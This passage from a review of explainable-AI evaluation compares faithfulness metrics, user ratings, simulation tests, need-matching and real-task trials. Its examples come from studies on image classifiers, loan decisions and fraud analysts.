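These were localisation scores, which measure whether a heatmap covers the object a human annotator outlined. A supporter of quality scores can fairly object that this is a poor measure of faithfulness, since a classifier may be relying on the background. The correlations also cover only images that the classifier labelled correctly, so they can't show whether a high score helps people reject a wrong label.

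Colin and colleagues avoided the first objection by using a deletion test. They recruited 1,150 people online for three tasks, each with about 240 usable participants. Most participants studied examples of a classifier's predictions with heatmaps from one of six methods, while the rest studied the same examples without heatmaps. Both groups then guessed the classifier's output on new images without heatmaps. The usefulness score was the heatmap group's accuracy divided by the other group's, so a score above 1 was an improvement.

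The methods' usefulness varied a lot by task. When the classifier was telling huskies from wolves by the background, Grad-CAM scored 1.34 for usefulness and plain gradient heatmaps scored 1.06. When it was classifying leaves, plain gradient heatmaps tied for best at 1.13 and Grad-CAM scored 1.10. When it was confusing two species of fox, no method helped. Faithfulness did not predict usefulness. The relationship was weak and possibly negative, and some of the least useful methods had among the best deletion scores. With six methods and only two tasks where any of them helped, the study could easily have missed a modest positive relationship, but a designer who picked the method with the best faithfulness score would have chosen badly.

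Colin and colleagues suggest that the fox result arose because a heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced the classifier, but not which features of those parts mattered. If the ears are highlighted in both species, the viewer still does not know whether the classifier relied on their shape, size or colour. The heatmaps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike, however faithful the heatmaps were.

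Kares and colleagues ran a similar comparison in 2025 with 166 graduates in information technology. For each of twelve image categories, participants saw three images with their heatmaps, estimated how often the classifier was right on that category, and predicted which of six more images it would get right. Each participant saw heatmaps from Grad-CAM, LIME or Guided Backpropagation, which traces positive gradients back to the image and mostly picks out edges.

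| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Monotonicity (higher is better) | 0.734 | 0.830 | 0.486 |
| Average error in estimating accuracy | 18.1 points | 20.3 points | 21.3 points |
| Wrong predictions about single images | 37% | 39% | 40% |

The top three rows are faithfulness scores. Insertion and monotonicity add pixels back instead of removing them. Guided Backpropagation scored best on two of these three scores and on four of the seven metrics overall, but people did best with Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM's lead over LIME was statistically reliable in both human tasks, and its lead over Guided Backpropagation was reliable in the first. The gaps are small, though, and accuracy estimates based on any of the three methods' maps would be far off.

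Within each method, some quality scores were associated with better human estimates. Better deletion scores accompanied better estimates for both Guided Backpropagation and LIME, which is the best evidence here for choosing by quality scores. For insertion, monotonicity and robustness, better scores accompanied worse estimates in at least one method. I would not rely heavily on any of these associations, because each is based on twelve categories and some categories are harder to judge than others.

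 They also do not answer the designer's question, which is whether a method with better scores beats one with worse scores.

Even reading the scores correctly can be hard. Kares and colleagues treat a low score on the Sparseness metric as the sign of a concise heatmap. Bommer and colleagues also used Quantus but treat a high score as the sign, which fits the formula they give. If Bommer and colleagues are right, Guided Backpropagation scored best on five metrics instead of four, and two of the associations that surprised Kares and colleagues were in the expected direction.

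### Two cheap substitutes: ratings and forward simulation

A designer who distrusts computed scores might ask a few people to rate the explanations or to guess the model's output from them. Both are quicker than a trial with loan officers. Colin and colleagues put the cost of their guessing test at about $50 per method and task, which weakens the argument that only computed scores are cheap enough for screening many methods.

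Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, compared people's ratings of explanations with how well they could guess a model's output. They trained 32 undergraduates and collected 2,166 responses on five explanation methods, using film reviews and a table of personal data from which a model predicted income. In forward simulation, students guessed the model's output on new cases before and after studying explanations of other cases. Half the model's predictions in this test were wrong, so students couldn't succeed by giving the true answer. In counterfactual simulation, students saw a case with its explanation and guessed what the model would do if the case changed slightly.

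Only two results were clear. LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11.3 percentage points, and a method that shows a similar known case raised accuracy in counterfactual simulation by 9.5 points. The similar-case method had an estimated effect of −2.6 points in forward simulation, so the same method may not do best on both simulation tests. Most estimates were uncertain by about ten points either way.

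Students also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. On the income data, an explanation that combined several methods got the second-highest rating, 5.1, but improved accuracy by only 0.3 points. On the film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. Ratings could therefore help slightly to predict accuracy, but Hase and Bansal found no evidence that they do.

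Guessing the model's output is still different from deciding well. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested this difference. The experiments used photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether the fat content was above a given percentage and was right 75% of the time. One type of explanation showed four meals that the AI had identified as similar, and the other listed the ingredients it had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people guessed the AI's answer. In another, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, 65 of them with both the AI's advice and explanations.

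| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses of the AI's answer | 64% | 64% |
| Preferred this type when guessing | 62% | 38% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Preferred this type when deciding | 37% | 63% |

A designer relying on forward simulation would have concluded that the choice of explanation did not matter. But people who saw similar meals were much better at overruling wrong advice than people who saw ingredient lists (p = 0.01). Preferences were no better a guide, since most people who made real decisions preferred the ingredient lists. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

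Overall accuracy did not differ reliably between the two types of explanation, because the AI was usually right and people did about equally well with either type when it was. The difference would matter more with a less accurate AI. If the AI were right only half the time and people behaved the same way, they would decide about 71% of cases correctly with similar meals and 65% with ingredient lists.

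Buçinca and colleagues think that guessing the AI's output forces people to study the explanation, whereas someone making a decision can skip it and accept the advice. This would explain why forward simulation misses differences in overreliance. Their study used one task and an invented AI, so it does not show that guessing tests always mislead. They also cite earlier work in which people who felt more confident performed worse. Replacing the people with software does not solve the problem either. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022), LIME and another method ranked in the same order of helpfulness for simulated users as for Hase and Bansal's students, but the task was again forward simulation.

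### Is faithfulness necessary?

Supporters of scoring can accept all these results and still argue that faithfulness is necessary but not sufficient. A faithful explanation may be too complicated, or may leave out what the user needs, as with the foxes' ears, but an unfaithful one would not help users find the model's errors. Supporters would therefore expect weak correlations, because researchers usually compare methods that are all at least somewhat faithful.

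Some evidence supports the reply. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times more when misleading explanations hid the bias than when truthful ones revealed it. That result concerns trust, but a faithfulness test should prevent this failure.

Colin and colleagues also tested heatmaps that ignored the classifier and marked eye-catching parts of the image. These heatmaps had usefulness scores of 0.95 for huskies and wolves, 1.02 for leaves and 0.94 for foxes. They were slightly worse than no heatmap in two of the three tasks, but several genuine explanation methods scored just as low on the fox images.

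Nguyen and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with the reply. Their own classifier-blind heatmap did about as well as Grad-CAM, and on unaltered everyday images it was among the heatmaps that helped people score 6 to 8 points above the classifier alone, compared with 4 points for the confidence score by itself. People who saw the classifier-blind heatmap rejected more labels, which helped when the classifier was wrong. An explanation can apparently improve decisions by making people more sceptical, even if it contains no information about the model.

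A better test would keep the form of the explanation fixed and vary only its faithfulness. The bank could give some officers the real SHAP values and others a version with a quarter, half or all of the values shuffled between features, then have them decide old applications, including many for which the AI's prediction was wrong. The real values would have to lead to better results than the prediction alone, since otherwise there would be no benefit to lose. If relative self-reliance fell steadily as shuffling increased, and relative AI reliance did not rise to compensate, faithfulness would be necessary for that benefit. If officers did equally well with shuffled values, the benefit must have come from something else, such as slowing down.

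The climate scientists have a stronger reason to use quality scores than the bank does. They want to learn what the network picked up about the climate, so an inaccurate description defeats their purpose regardless of any later decision. The bank has good reason to drop a method that clearly fails, as the attention scores did on the altered reviews, but only weak reason to prefer one of the remaining methods for a slightly better deletion score.

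## The case for matching the explanation to the question, the task and the user

Supporters of matching argue that no explanation method is best in general, but that one may be best for a given question, task and user. They think a designer should start with the reader, while a deletion score is the same whoever reads the explanation. The applicant for the $15,000 loan wants to know how to get the money, but the loan officer wants to know whether to believe the model. One list of SHAP values is unlikely to serve both well.

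Some earlier results fit this view. Colin and colleagues' heatmaps, for example, helped with huskies and wolves but not with foxes. It would also fit the view if analyses that pool many experiments found no type of explanation best overall, since gains on some tasks could cancel out losses on others. But the view is only useful to a designer who can work out which explanation fits before running a trial.

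### From questions to types of explanation

In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) compiled a bank of questions people ask about AI systems. They started with the questions that existing kinds of explanation could answer, then added others about the model's data, output and performance. They also interviewed 20 designers of AI products at IBM about what users wanted to know. The interviews produced 170 user questions, 124 of which fell into the bank's nine categories.

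*Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) matches each category to explanations and software. Here are seven of the nine categories, with invented questions about the loan.

| Category | Question about the loan | Suggested explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Why | Why does the model predict default? | The features that mattered most, a rule that the application meets, or similar cases with the same prediction |
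| Why not | Why doesn't it predict repayment? | The changes needed for the other prediction, or typical cases that received it |
| How to be that | What would she have to change? | A counterfactual explanation |
| How to still be this | How far could her debts fall before the prediction changed? | Ranges or rules that guarantee the same prediction |
| What if | What if she borrowed $10,000? | The model's prediction for the altered application |
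| How | How does the model judge applicants in general? | A global explanation |
| Performance | How often is it wrong? | Accuracy, uncertainty and known limitations |

The guide has no separate category for "What else is like this?" because it treats similar cases as one possible answer to a "why" question. One designer told Liao and colleagues that users of a tool for analysing natural resources already reasoned by analogy, so similar examples suited them. Another, who worked on supply-chain software, said that users needed to know why a delivery would be late so they could decide what to do next. They could do nothing about bad weather, but a phone call might fix a smaller problem.

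The guide narrows the choice only a little for a "why" question, since it suggests LIME, SHAP, rules and similar cases, which are most of the options the bank started with. The similar cases it suggests also share the model's prediction, so they can only support it. An officer checking for a mistake would learn more from similar applicants regardless of what the model predicted for them, especially any who repaid.

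Liao and colleagues built the guide from surveys of explanation methods and feedback from five data scientists and researchers, and offer it only as a suggestion. The guide can therefore show that an explanation addresses the user's question, but not that it improves a decision. The 2020 interviews also identified five things that affect which questions people ask: their motive, the stage of use, the type of algorithm or data, the decision and the kind of user. The paper does not say how each one changes the questions. *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023) found only a few papers that had used the question bank to study users' needs empirically.

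Asking users directly can fill some of this gap. In the 2021 paper, a team designing software to predict which patients would have an unplanned hospital stay collected 54 questions from nine doctors and research nurses. One participant asked twelve, including what a patient's main risk factors were, what change in care might help, and whom the training data covered. She wanted to know about the model and its data so that she could judge when to rely on her own experience instead. A single explanation chosen for her would have left most of her questions unanswered.

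### One loan model, two users

Vermeire, Laugel and colleagues (2021), in *How to choose an Explainability Method?*, propose a more formal procedure. Researchers fill in an identity card for each explanation method, including the data it accepts, the information it gives, how closely it follows the model and how much its output varies by chance. Someone at the bank then interviews the user with a questionnaire and fills in a second card on her needs and constraints. Vermeire and colleagues keep the cards separate because users describe their goals, while developers describe algorithms. An expert compares the two cards and records the reasons for the choice.

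For the loan model, the needs cards might include these entries.

| | Applicant | Loan officer |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To succeed with a later application | To decide whether to accept the prediction |
| Information needed | How to change the decision | Why the model predicts default, comparable cases, and how far to rely on it |
| Background | Knows her own finances | Knows lending and the bank's data |
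| Time | Can study a letter at home | Has a few minutes |
| Limits on disclosure | Cannot see other customers' records | Can see past cases |
| Stability | The advice should still hold when she reapplies | Similar applicants should get similar explanations |

The applicant's card points fairly clearly to a counterfactual explanation that changes only what she can change. The earlier example cut her debt payments from 38% to 25% of her income, which on $42,000 a year means paying about $455 less each month. She can work out whether that is possible. The stability entry also shows that she might meet the target and still be refused if the bank retrains its model before she reapplies, a problem that no deletion test would detect.

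SHAP, LIME, rules and similar cases all remain options under the officer's card. The bank could decide between SHAP and LIME by asking whether she wants a comparison with the average applicant (SHAP) or the effect of small changes (LIME). Neither card shows whether she would catch more mistakes with a feature attribution or with past cases. How far to rely on the model is a question about its performance, and for such questions Liao and colleagues suggest providing information about uncertainty and limitations. Careful matching could therefore lead the bank to choose a confidence score instead of an explanation method.

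Vermeire and colleagues acknowledge that no general rule connects needs to methods, so they want an expert to analyse each case. In 2021 they were still planning to check the resulting choices with users. An easy first check would be to give the same completed cards to several experts separately. If they chose different methods, the choices would reflect the experts' preferences rather than how well each method fits the needs on the cards.

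### Cognitive fit theory

Research on graphs and tables suggests why matching might work. Early comparisons of the two gave inconsistent results, and in 1991 Iris Vessey proposed cognitive fit theory to explain them. People solve a problem by building a mental picture of it from the task and the display. If the display doesn't suit the task, they have to convert the information before they can use it, which takes time and can introduce errors. TheorizeIt's *Cognitive fit theory*, an entry on a reference site for information-systems research, quotes her conclusion that a match makes problem-solving effective and efficient.

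Suppose the loan officer wants to know exactly how much the applicant repaid in March. She can read the figure from a table, but on a graph she has to estimate it from the height of a line. If she wants to know whether the repayments are shrinking, she can see that at a glance on the graph instead of comparing twelve numbers in the table. An experiment in *Using Geographical Information Systems for Decision Making* extended the theory to maps. People decided faster and more accurately with a map than with a table when the task depended on which areas were next to each other.

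Vessey and Galletta (1991) concluded in *Cognitive Fit* that designers should study the task and choose a display that supports it. They expected little benefit from giving individual managers the displays they wanted. This is a warning for designers who choose explanations by asking people what they want to see.

The theory has limits, however. The officer can read the March figure directly from the table of repayments, but a chart of SHAP values does not show whether the applicant will repay. A better format can make the chart easier to read, but the officer still cannot tell from it whether the prediction is right.

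### Written rationales on puzzles and logic questions

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared several kinds of support on a visual task and a verbal one. The visual task used RAVEN puzzles, in which people work out the rule behind a grid of abstract shapes and choose the missing panel from eight options. The verbal task used logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The participants were students with STEM backgrounds, and they were paid for each correct answer.

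In the first study, 27 students each worked on up to 16 puzzles and answered every puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation. In one block of puzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave both the answer and a written rationale. In the other, a neural network called DCNet gave the answer, and a saliency map showed which parts of the puzzle changed DCNet's output most when covered.

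Students' accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after they saw the explanation. Their confidence, on a five-point scale, was 3.66 at first and 3.61 after the AI's answer, then rose to 3.81 after the explanation (p = 0.01). So the explanations made students more confident without making their answers more accurate. The group was small, and an exploratory analysis found no sign that explanations helped more when the AI was wrong.

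In the second study, 100 students, split evenly across five conditions, each attempted ten hard puzzles. The AI was right on six puzzles and wrong on four. Students working alone got 24.6% right, and the four groups with AI support got between 53.5% and 60.5%. There were no reliable differences among these four groups, so there is no clear evidence that written rationales, saliency maps or the AI's probabilities for each option helped more than the prediction alone.

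The averages still suggest that rationales may make people less likely to correct the AI's mistakes. Students who read them found the right answer on 16.2% of the puzzles the AI got wrong, compared with 37.5% for students who saw probabilities, though the overall test across conditions fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). Cohen and colleagues also calculated that the system would have scored 69.5% if it had used the AI's answer whenever its top two probabilities were more than ten points apart, and the student's answer otherwise.

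The result was very different on the LSAT questions. Eighty students answered ten questions each, and the AI was again right on six. ChatGPT-5 supplied the predictions, written rationales and probabilities, and another group read explanations adapted from a commercial study guide.

| Shown to the students | Accuracy | Chose the AI's answer when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong |
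|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| AI's probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Expert explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| AI's written rationale | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Written rationales raised accuracy by 24 points over the prediction alone, and Cohen and colleagues report that they reliably outperformed all three other conditions. Only the group given rationales beat the AI's own accuracy of 60%. The rationales appear to have helped students both follow correct advice and overrule wrong advice, which few explanation methods do. But nobody answered the LSAT questions without AI support, so the study does not establish complementary performance.

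These figures warrant caution, partly because each condition had only 20 students. The recovery rates in the last column are based on 80 decisions each, of which 38 were successful with rationales and 22 with the prediction alone. The paper also reports the same test statistic, H(3) = 22.30, and the same effect size for both LSAT accuracy and recovery from wrong advice. Identical values for two different measures are unlikely, so anyone relying on the significance tests should check them against the published data. The percentages are consistent with each other. With rationales, for example, 60% of 89.2 plus 40% of 47.5 gives 72.5.

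It is also unclear whether the rationales worked as explanations of the AI's choice. The prompt asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two about every answer option, and Cohen and colleagues showed its output unedited. A student may therefore have read a good argument for the right answer even when the AI had picked another. That helps with a logic question, but a bank would not get the same help from a rationale that only supported the prediction of default.

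The comparison between the two tasks is weaker still. The puzzle study used different models for different conditions. The researchers also selected ten puzzles for each condition to produce the six-to-four split, so the groups may have faced puzzles of unequal difficulty. Claude had trouble counting the shapes in some puzzles, so the researchers added the counts to its prompt. Its rationales may have failed because it understood the puzzles poorly, in which case a better model could change the result.

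Cohen and colleagues suggest that written rationales suit the LSAT because its questions are also verbal, while on the puzzles people have to turn words back into shapes. Cognitive fit theory would predict this, but it would also predict that saliency maps suit the puzzles, and these did not reliably beat the prediction alone. They acknowledge that the task, the model and the quality of the support all changed together, so the study cannot show which of them caused the difference.

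### Matching the explanation to the person

Two officers with the same task might still need different explanations. Need for cognition is a personality trait, measured by questionnaire, of seeking out and enjoying effortful thinking. Earlier work suggested that people who score high on it would examine AI advice more critically.

Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, reanalysed data from 146 people who judged loan applications and 96 who screened job candidates. They compared local, feature-based explanations with "model-centric" ones (rules or summaries of the model's behaviour). When the AI was right, local explanations were associated with better decisions. The coefficients imply that roughly 49% of decisions were correct with model-centric explanations and 59% with local ones when the AI expressed low confidence, rising to 73% and 81% when it expressed high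 confidence. The AI's stated confidence made more difference than the type of explanation.

When the AI was wrong and expressed low confidence, the effect of the explanation seemed to depend on the user's need for cognition. Among people with a low need for cognition, 28% copied the wrong answer with model-centric explanations and 11% with local ones. Among people with a high need for cognition, copying rose from 17% to 24% with local explanations. Cau and Spano suggest that analytical people may have thought harder about the local explanation and convinced themselves it was right.

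This evidence is too weak to justify a bank assigning explanations by personality. The analysis covers only 133 decisions, fewer than one per participant, and the result is only just significant (p = 0.041). The percentages also fit poorly with the paper's own coefficients, which imply changes in the same direction but at very different levels. For job screening, the coefficients imply that local explanations reduced copying from about 81% to 62% in the low group and increased it from about 67% to 80% in the high group.

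The loan study also doesn't cleanly compare local with global explanations, because its model-centric condition used Anchors, a method that finds a rule covering the individual prediction. Liao and colleagues classify such rules as local. The difference between the conditions may therefore be partly one of numbers versus rules.

*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), Cau and Spano's original report on the loan study, also tested counterfactual explanations. Feature-based explanations did not reliably improve accuracy over the other forms of AI support, and counterfactuals came closest to doing so. This result fits poorly with the question-based mapping, because the participants were deciding on loans as an officer would, and the mapping would give the counterfactual to the applicant first.

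### Letting users choose, or a program choose for them

A designer who doesn't know which question an officer will ask could offer answers to several. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 306 people and ten loan applications. The study used the question bank to choose five methods: SHAP, counterfactuals, a chart of one feature's overall effect, a tool for trying altered applications, and the path through a decision tree. Participants first decided alone and then saw the AI's prediction, which was right on 70% of applications.

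One group saw only the prediction, and another could open the five explanations from a dashboard. A third group requested them through a scripted chatbot, and a fourth used a version that also directed people back to the features behind their first decision. The last group typed questions to an assistant built on the language model GPT-4, which used the same five methods and described the results.

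| Support | Joint accuracy | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62% | 0.35 | 0.57 | 22 minutes |
| Dashboard | 65% | 0.50 | 0.29 | 34 minutes |
| Scripted chatbot | 67% | 0.60 | 0.23 | 52 minutes |
| Chatbot that returned to people's own reasons | 64% | 0.52 | 0.26 | 45 minutes |
| GPT-4 assistant | 63% | 0.48 | 0.11 | 62 minutes |

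Joint accuracy did not differ reliably between the groups (p = 0.059), and no group reached the AI's 70%. Every group with explanations gave up more of its own correct answers than the prediction-only group did. The group using the GPT-4 assistant had the lowest relative self-reliance, reliably below the dashboard group's, and was also worse than the other explanation groups at identifying the features that were important to the model's predictions. He and colleagues think that having many explanations available led people to overestimate how well they understood the system.

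Supporters of matching can reply that the experiment left out the most relevant question, which is how well the system performs. He and colleagues selected only the six categories in the bank that concern the reasons for a prediction, and none of the five methods directly told participants how likely the prediction was to be wrong. The participants were also online workers, and those in the chatbot groups had to view at least two explanations in each conversation whether or not they had a question. Even so, a designer cannot assume that people who are offered enough explanations will find the one that fits.

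A program could make the choice instead. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), whom Cau and Spano cite, apply offline reinforcement learning to AI-assisted decisions. The program learns from records of past decisions which form of support to give in each situation. For the bank, it might learn to show similar cases to new officers when the model's confidence is low, and only the prediction to everyone else.

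Such a program can work without a theory of why an explanation fits, but it needs a lot of data. If the bank compared four types of support for two kinds of officer at two levels of confidence, it would have 16 combinations to test. To get 80 wrong predictions in each, as Cohen and colleagues had in each condition, it would need 1,280 in total. With a model that is right 80% of the time, that means about 6,400 decisions on old applications with known outcomes. The bank could still apply what the program learned to new applicants, but it would have found the fit by trial rather than by filling in cards.

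### Has anyone predicted the fit in advance?

Most of the evidence for fit comes from researchers interpreting results they already had. Cohen and colleagues suggested that words suit verbal questions only after seeing which support did best. Cau and Spano predicted that need for cognition would change the effect of an explanation, but not in which direction, and their analytical participants behaved differently from what earlier work suggested. He and colleagues preregistered a prediction that the scripted chatbot would produce more appropriate reliance than the dashboard, but it did not.

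Researchers have had more success predicting how people use explanations to guess a model's output. In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022), people guessed how an AI would classify images that were easy for humans. Without explanations, they expected it to be right 73% of the time, apparently because they assumed it would classify the images as they did. The researchers had predicted that explanations would bring people's guesses closer to the AI's output mainly when the AI was wrong, and all their registered hypotheses held.

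Two more recent projects simulate the user. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) describes a computer model of how people learn from rules, numerical weights or both. The model reproduced most of the differences between the explanations seen in 27,600 responses from 340 people. *CoAX* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) models the strategies people use to read feature attributions and proposes running experiments on the simulated users when real ones would cost too much.

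All three predict how well people anticipate an AI, and Buçinca and colleagues' 2020 experiments showed that results on that task can differ from results on real decisions. Prediction tasks can also differ from one another. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of research on saliency maps, points out that people asked to predict an AI's output may need to detect a bias in one study and understand the causes of its errors in another. An explanation that helps people predict the AI in one study may therefore not help in another, even if the instructions are the same.

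Comparing the loan model's two users, applicants and officers, would be a fairer test of matching. Before collecting any data, the bank could record two predictions: that applicants choose more effective changes to their finances with counterfactuals than with similar cases, and that officers overrule more wrong predictions with similar cases than with counterfactuals, without rejecting more correct ones. If both held, the cards would have identified the better explanation for each user in advance. If counterfactuals worked better for both, as the loan study suggests they might, the bank could show everyone counterfactuals.

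## The case for testing methods on the real task

An explanation's quality score only weakly predicts how well people decide with it, and researchers have rarely predicted which explanation would best suit a task. Supporters of testing conclude that the bank can find the right method only by trying the candidates with its own loan officers. Explanations also take time to read and can mislead, so an untested one might leave the bank worse off than if its officers saw only the AI's prediction.

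In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) call for application-grounded evaluation, which tests explanations with real users on the real task. They want these tests to use data from the system in use, a measure of success based on the organisation's goals, and enough cases and comparison groups to isolate the effect of the explanation.

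Few studies meet all these conditions. In a 2018 experiment that Amarasinghe and colleagues discuss, five anaesthetists used records of past operations to judge whether patients were at risk of low blood oxygen. They did better with a model's predictions and SHAP explanations than with neither. But nobody saw the predictions without the explanations, so the predictions alone may account for the improvement.

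Two trials at an online retailer come closer to the ideal. Both tested LIME, TreeSHAP (a version of SHAP for models built from decision trees) and TreeInterpreter (another feature attribution method for such models). The same three professional fraud analysts took part in both, yet the trials led to different conclusions.

### Three fraud analysts and three explanation methods

The retailer's model gives each purchase a fraud score from 0 to 1,000. The system automatically approves purchases that score under 500 and rejects those above 617. Analysts review the ones in between, along with a few that other rules flag, using details such as the addresses, the items and the card's history. So they mostly see purchases that the score doesn't clearly mark as legitimate or fraudulent.

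In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) had the analysts review 200 purchases with only the transaction data, then 200 with the model's score added, and then 300 with each of three explanation methods added. All three methods used the same layout, which listed the six features that contributed most to the score, in red if they raised suspicion and green if they lowered it. The researchers selected the purchases so that half were fraudulent.

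| Shown to the analysts | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Legitimate purchases blocked | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |
| Data, score and TreeSHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |

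The score made the analysts faster but cut their accuracy by 11 points, to about the level of guessing. With explanations, accuracy was 5.5 to 8.7 points higher than with the score alone, but the gain was not statistically significant.

Amarasinghe and colleagues later described the gain as significant, although Jesus and colleagues reported in both their table and text that it was not. The choice of test may explain the discrepancy. A simple comparison of TreeSHAP with the score alone gives a p-value of about 0.06, which is below the trial's significance threshold of 0.10, but it would not be after the adjustment Jesus and colleagues made for multiple comparisons. They had also planned the trial to detect differences of 15 points, so it could easily have missed a real gain half that size.

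The results gave the retailer little help in choosing a method. Accuracy did not differ reliably between the three, even though their explanations were often quite different. TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter shared 53% of their listed features, and LIME and TreeInterpreter only 23.5%. The analysts worked fastest with TreeInterpreter and rated it most favourably. They liked LIME least, perhaps because one feature appeared in 90% of its explanations. The analysts were most accurate when they saw neither a score nor an explanation.

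### Percent dollar regret

Accuracy counts the blocking of a legitimate $20 purchase and the approval of a fraudulent $2,000 one as equal mistakes. In their 2022 trial, Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore used percent dollar regret, which measures how much of the possible revenue is lost to wrong decisions:

percent dollar regret = 100 × (expected revenue lost through wrong decisions) ÷ (expected revenue if every decision were right)

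The costs are based on the retailer's records and conversations with the analysts. A legitimate customer's later purchases are worth about three times the current one, so approving a legitimate $100 purchase is worth $400. Blocking it has an expected loss of $80, based on an assumed 50% chance of losing the $100 sale and 10% chance of losing the $300 of later business.

Approving a fraudulent $100 purchase costs $300, which covers the lost goods, the card processor's charges and the risk of attracting more fraud. The paper prints the weight for this penalty as −3 but describes it as three times the purchase's value, and the formula only makes sense if the penalty adds to the loss. Blocking a fraudulent purchase neither earns nor loses anything.

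Suppose an analyst reviews 20 purchases of $100 each, three of them fraudulent. Perfect decisions would bring in 17 × $400 = $6,800. If she blocks two legitimate purchases and gets everything else right, she loses $160 and her regret is 2.4%. If her only mistakes are approving two of the frauds, she loses $600 and her regret is 8.8%. Her accuracy is 90% in both cases. If one of those two frauds had been for $1,000, her regret would have been 48.5%.

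### A second trial with placebo explanations

Amarasinghe and colleagues also restored the true fraud rate of 15% among reviewed purchases. The analysts could now escalate a purchase to a senior colleague, as they do at work. The researchers counted every escalated purchase as a correct decision but added ten minutes to its time. Each condition had 500 purchases.

Two of the conditions used placebo explanations, which look like real ones but contain nothing useful. Random explanations listed features picked at random. Irrelevant explanations listed facts such as the seconds on the purchase's timestamp or the last two digits of the buyer's IP address. If explanations improve decisions just by making people pause, a placebo should work too. Nguyen and colleagues' experiment allowed a similar check because it included a heatmap that didn't depend on the classifier.

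| Shown to the analysts | Regret | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Average time | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 79.2 s | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 51.3 s | 2.2% |
| Data, score and TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 67.3 s | 3.2% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 65.6 s | 2.8% |
| Data, score and LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 57.7 s | 2.6% |
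| Data, score and random explanation | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 56.3 s | 1.2% |
| Data, score and irrelevant explanation | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 62.2 s | 1.6% |

No explanation reliably changed regret compared with the score alone, and the random explanations did about as well as the real ones. The researchers repeated the calculation with other costs, for example by setting the penalty for approving a fraud at one to six times the purchase's value, and found no significant difference with any combination.

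LIME had both the highest accuracy and the highest regret, so a designer who looked only at accuracy might have picked the most expensive method. Accuracy is a particularly poor guide when fraud is rare. An analyst who approved every purchase would have been right 85% of the time, a higher accuracy than in any condition in the table.

Analysts were also reliably slower with TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter explanations than with the score alone, by 16 and 14 seconds. These averages appear to include the ten-minute penalty for escalations. Without it, each method would have added about 10 seconds. The penalty accounts for a larger share of the time that the score itself saved, about 22 of 28 seconds, because analysts escalated less often with the score.

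The analysts nevertheless felt better informed with explanations. They said they were sure of their decision 24% of the time with the score alone, 27% with TreeSHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. The increases for TreeInterpreter and LIME were statistically significant. The analysts also recognised the placebos as poor, and rated the information on the screen lower than when they had only the transaction data, even though that data was still there. But the real explanations did not reliably improve their decisions. A survey would have led the retailer to add explanations that slowed its staff for no measurable benefit.

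### Why the two trials reached different conclusions

Amarasinghe and colleagues think the changes in design explain the difference, and they emphasise the changes in the fraud rate and the measure of success. We can check how much these two changes alone explain by applying each trial's error rates to the other trial's mix of purchases.

Suppose the analysts had caught frauds and blocked legitimate purchases at their 2021 rates, but only 15% of the purchases had been fraudulent. The explanations would still have looked helpful. Accuracy would have been about 72% with the score alone and 78% to 80% with explanations. If all purchases had the same value, regret would have been about 14% with the score alone and 12% with explanations.

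The reverse calculation gives the opposite result. At the 2022 error rates with half the purchases fraudulent, accuracy would have been about 69% with the score alone and 64% to 65% with explanations. The new fraud rate and the new measure can't explain the reversal through arithmetic alone, so the analysts must have behaved differently. The largest change was in the score-only condition, where they caught 25% of frauds in 2021 and 49% in 2022.

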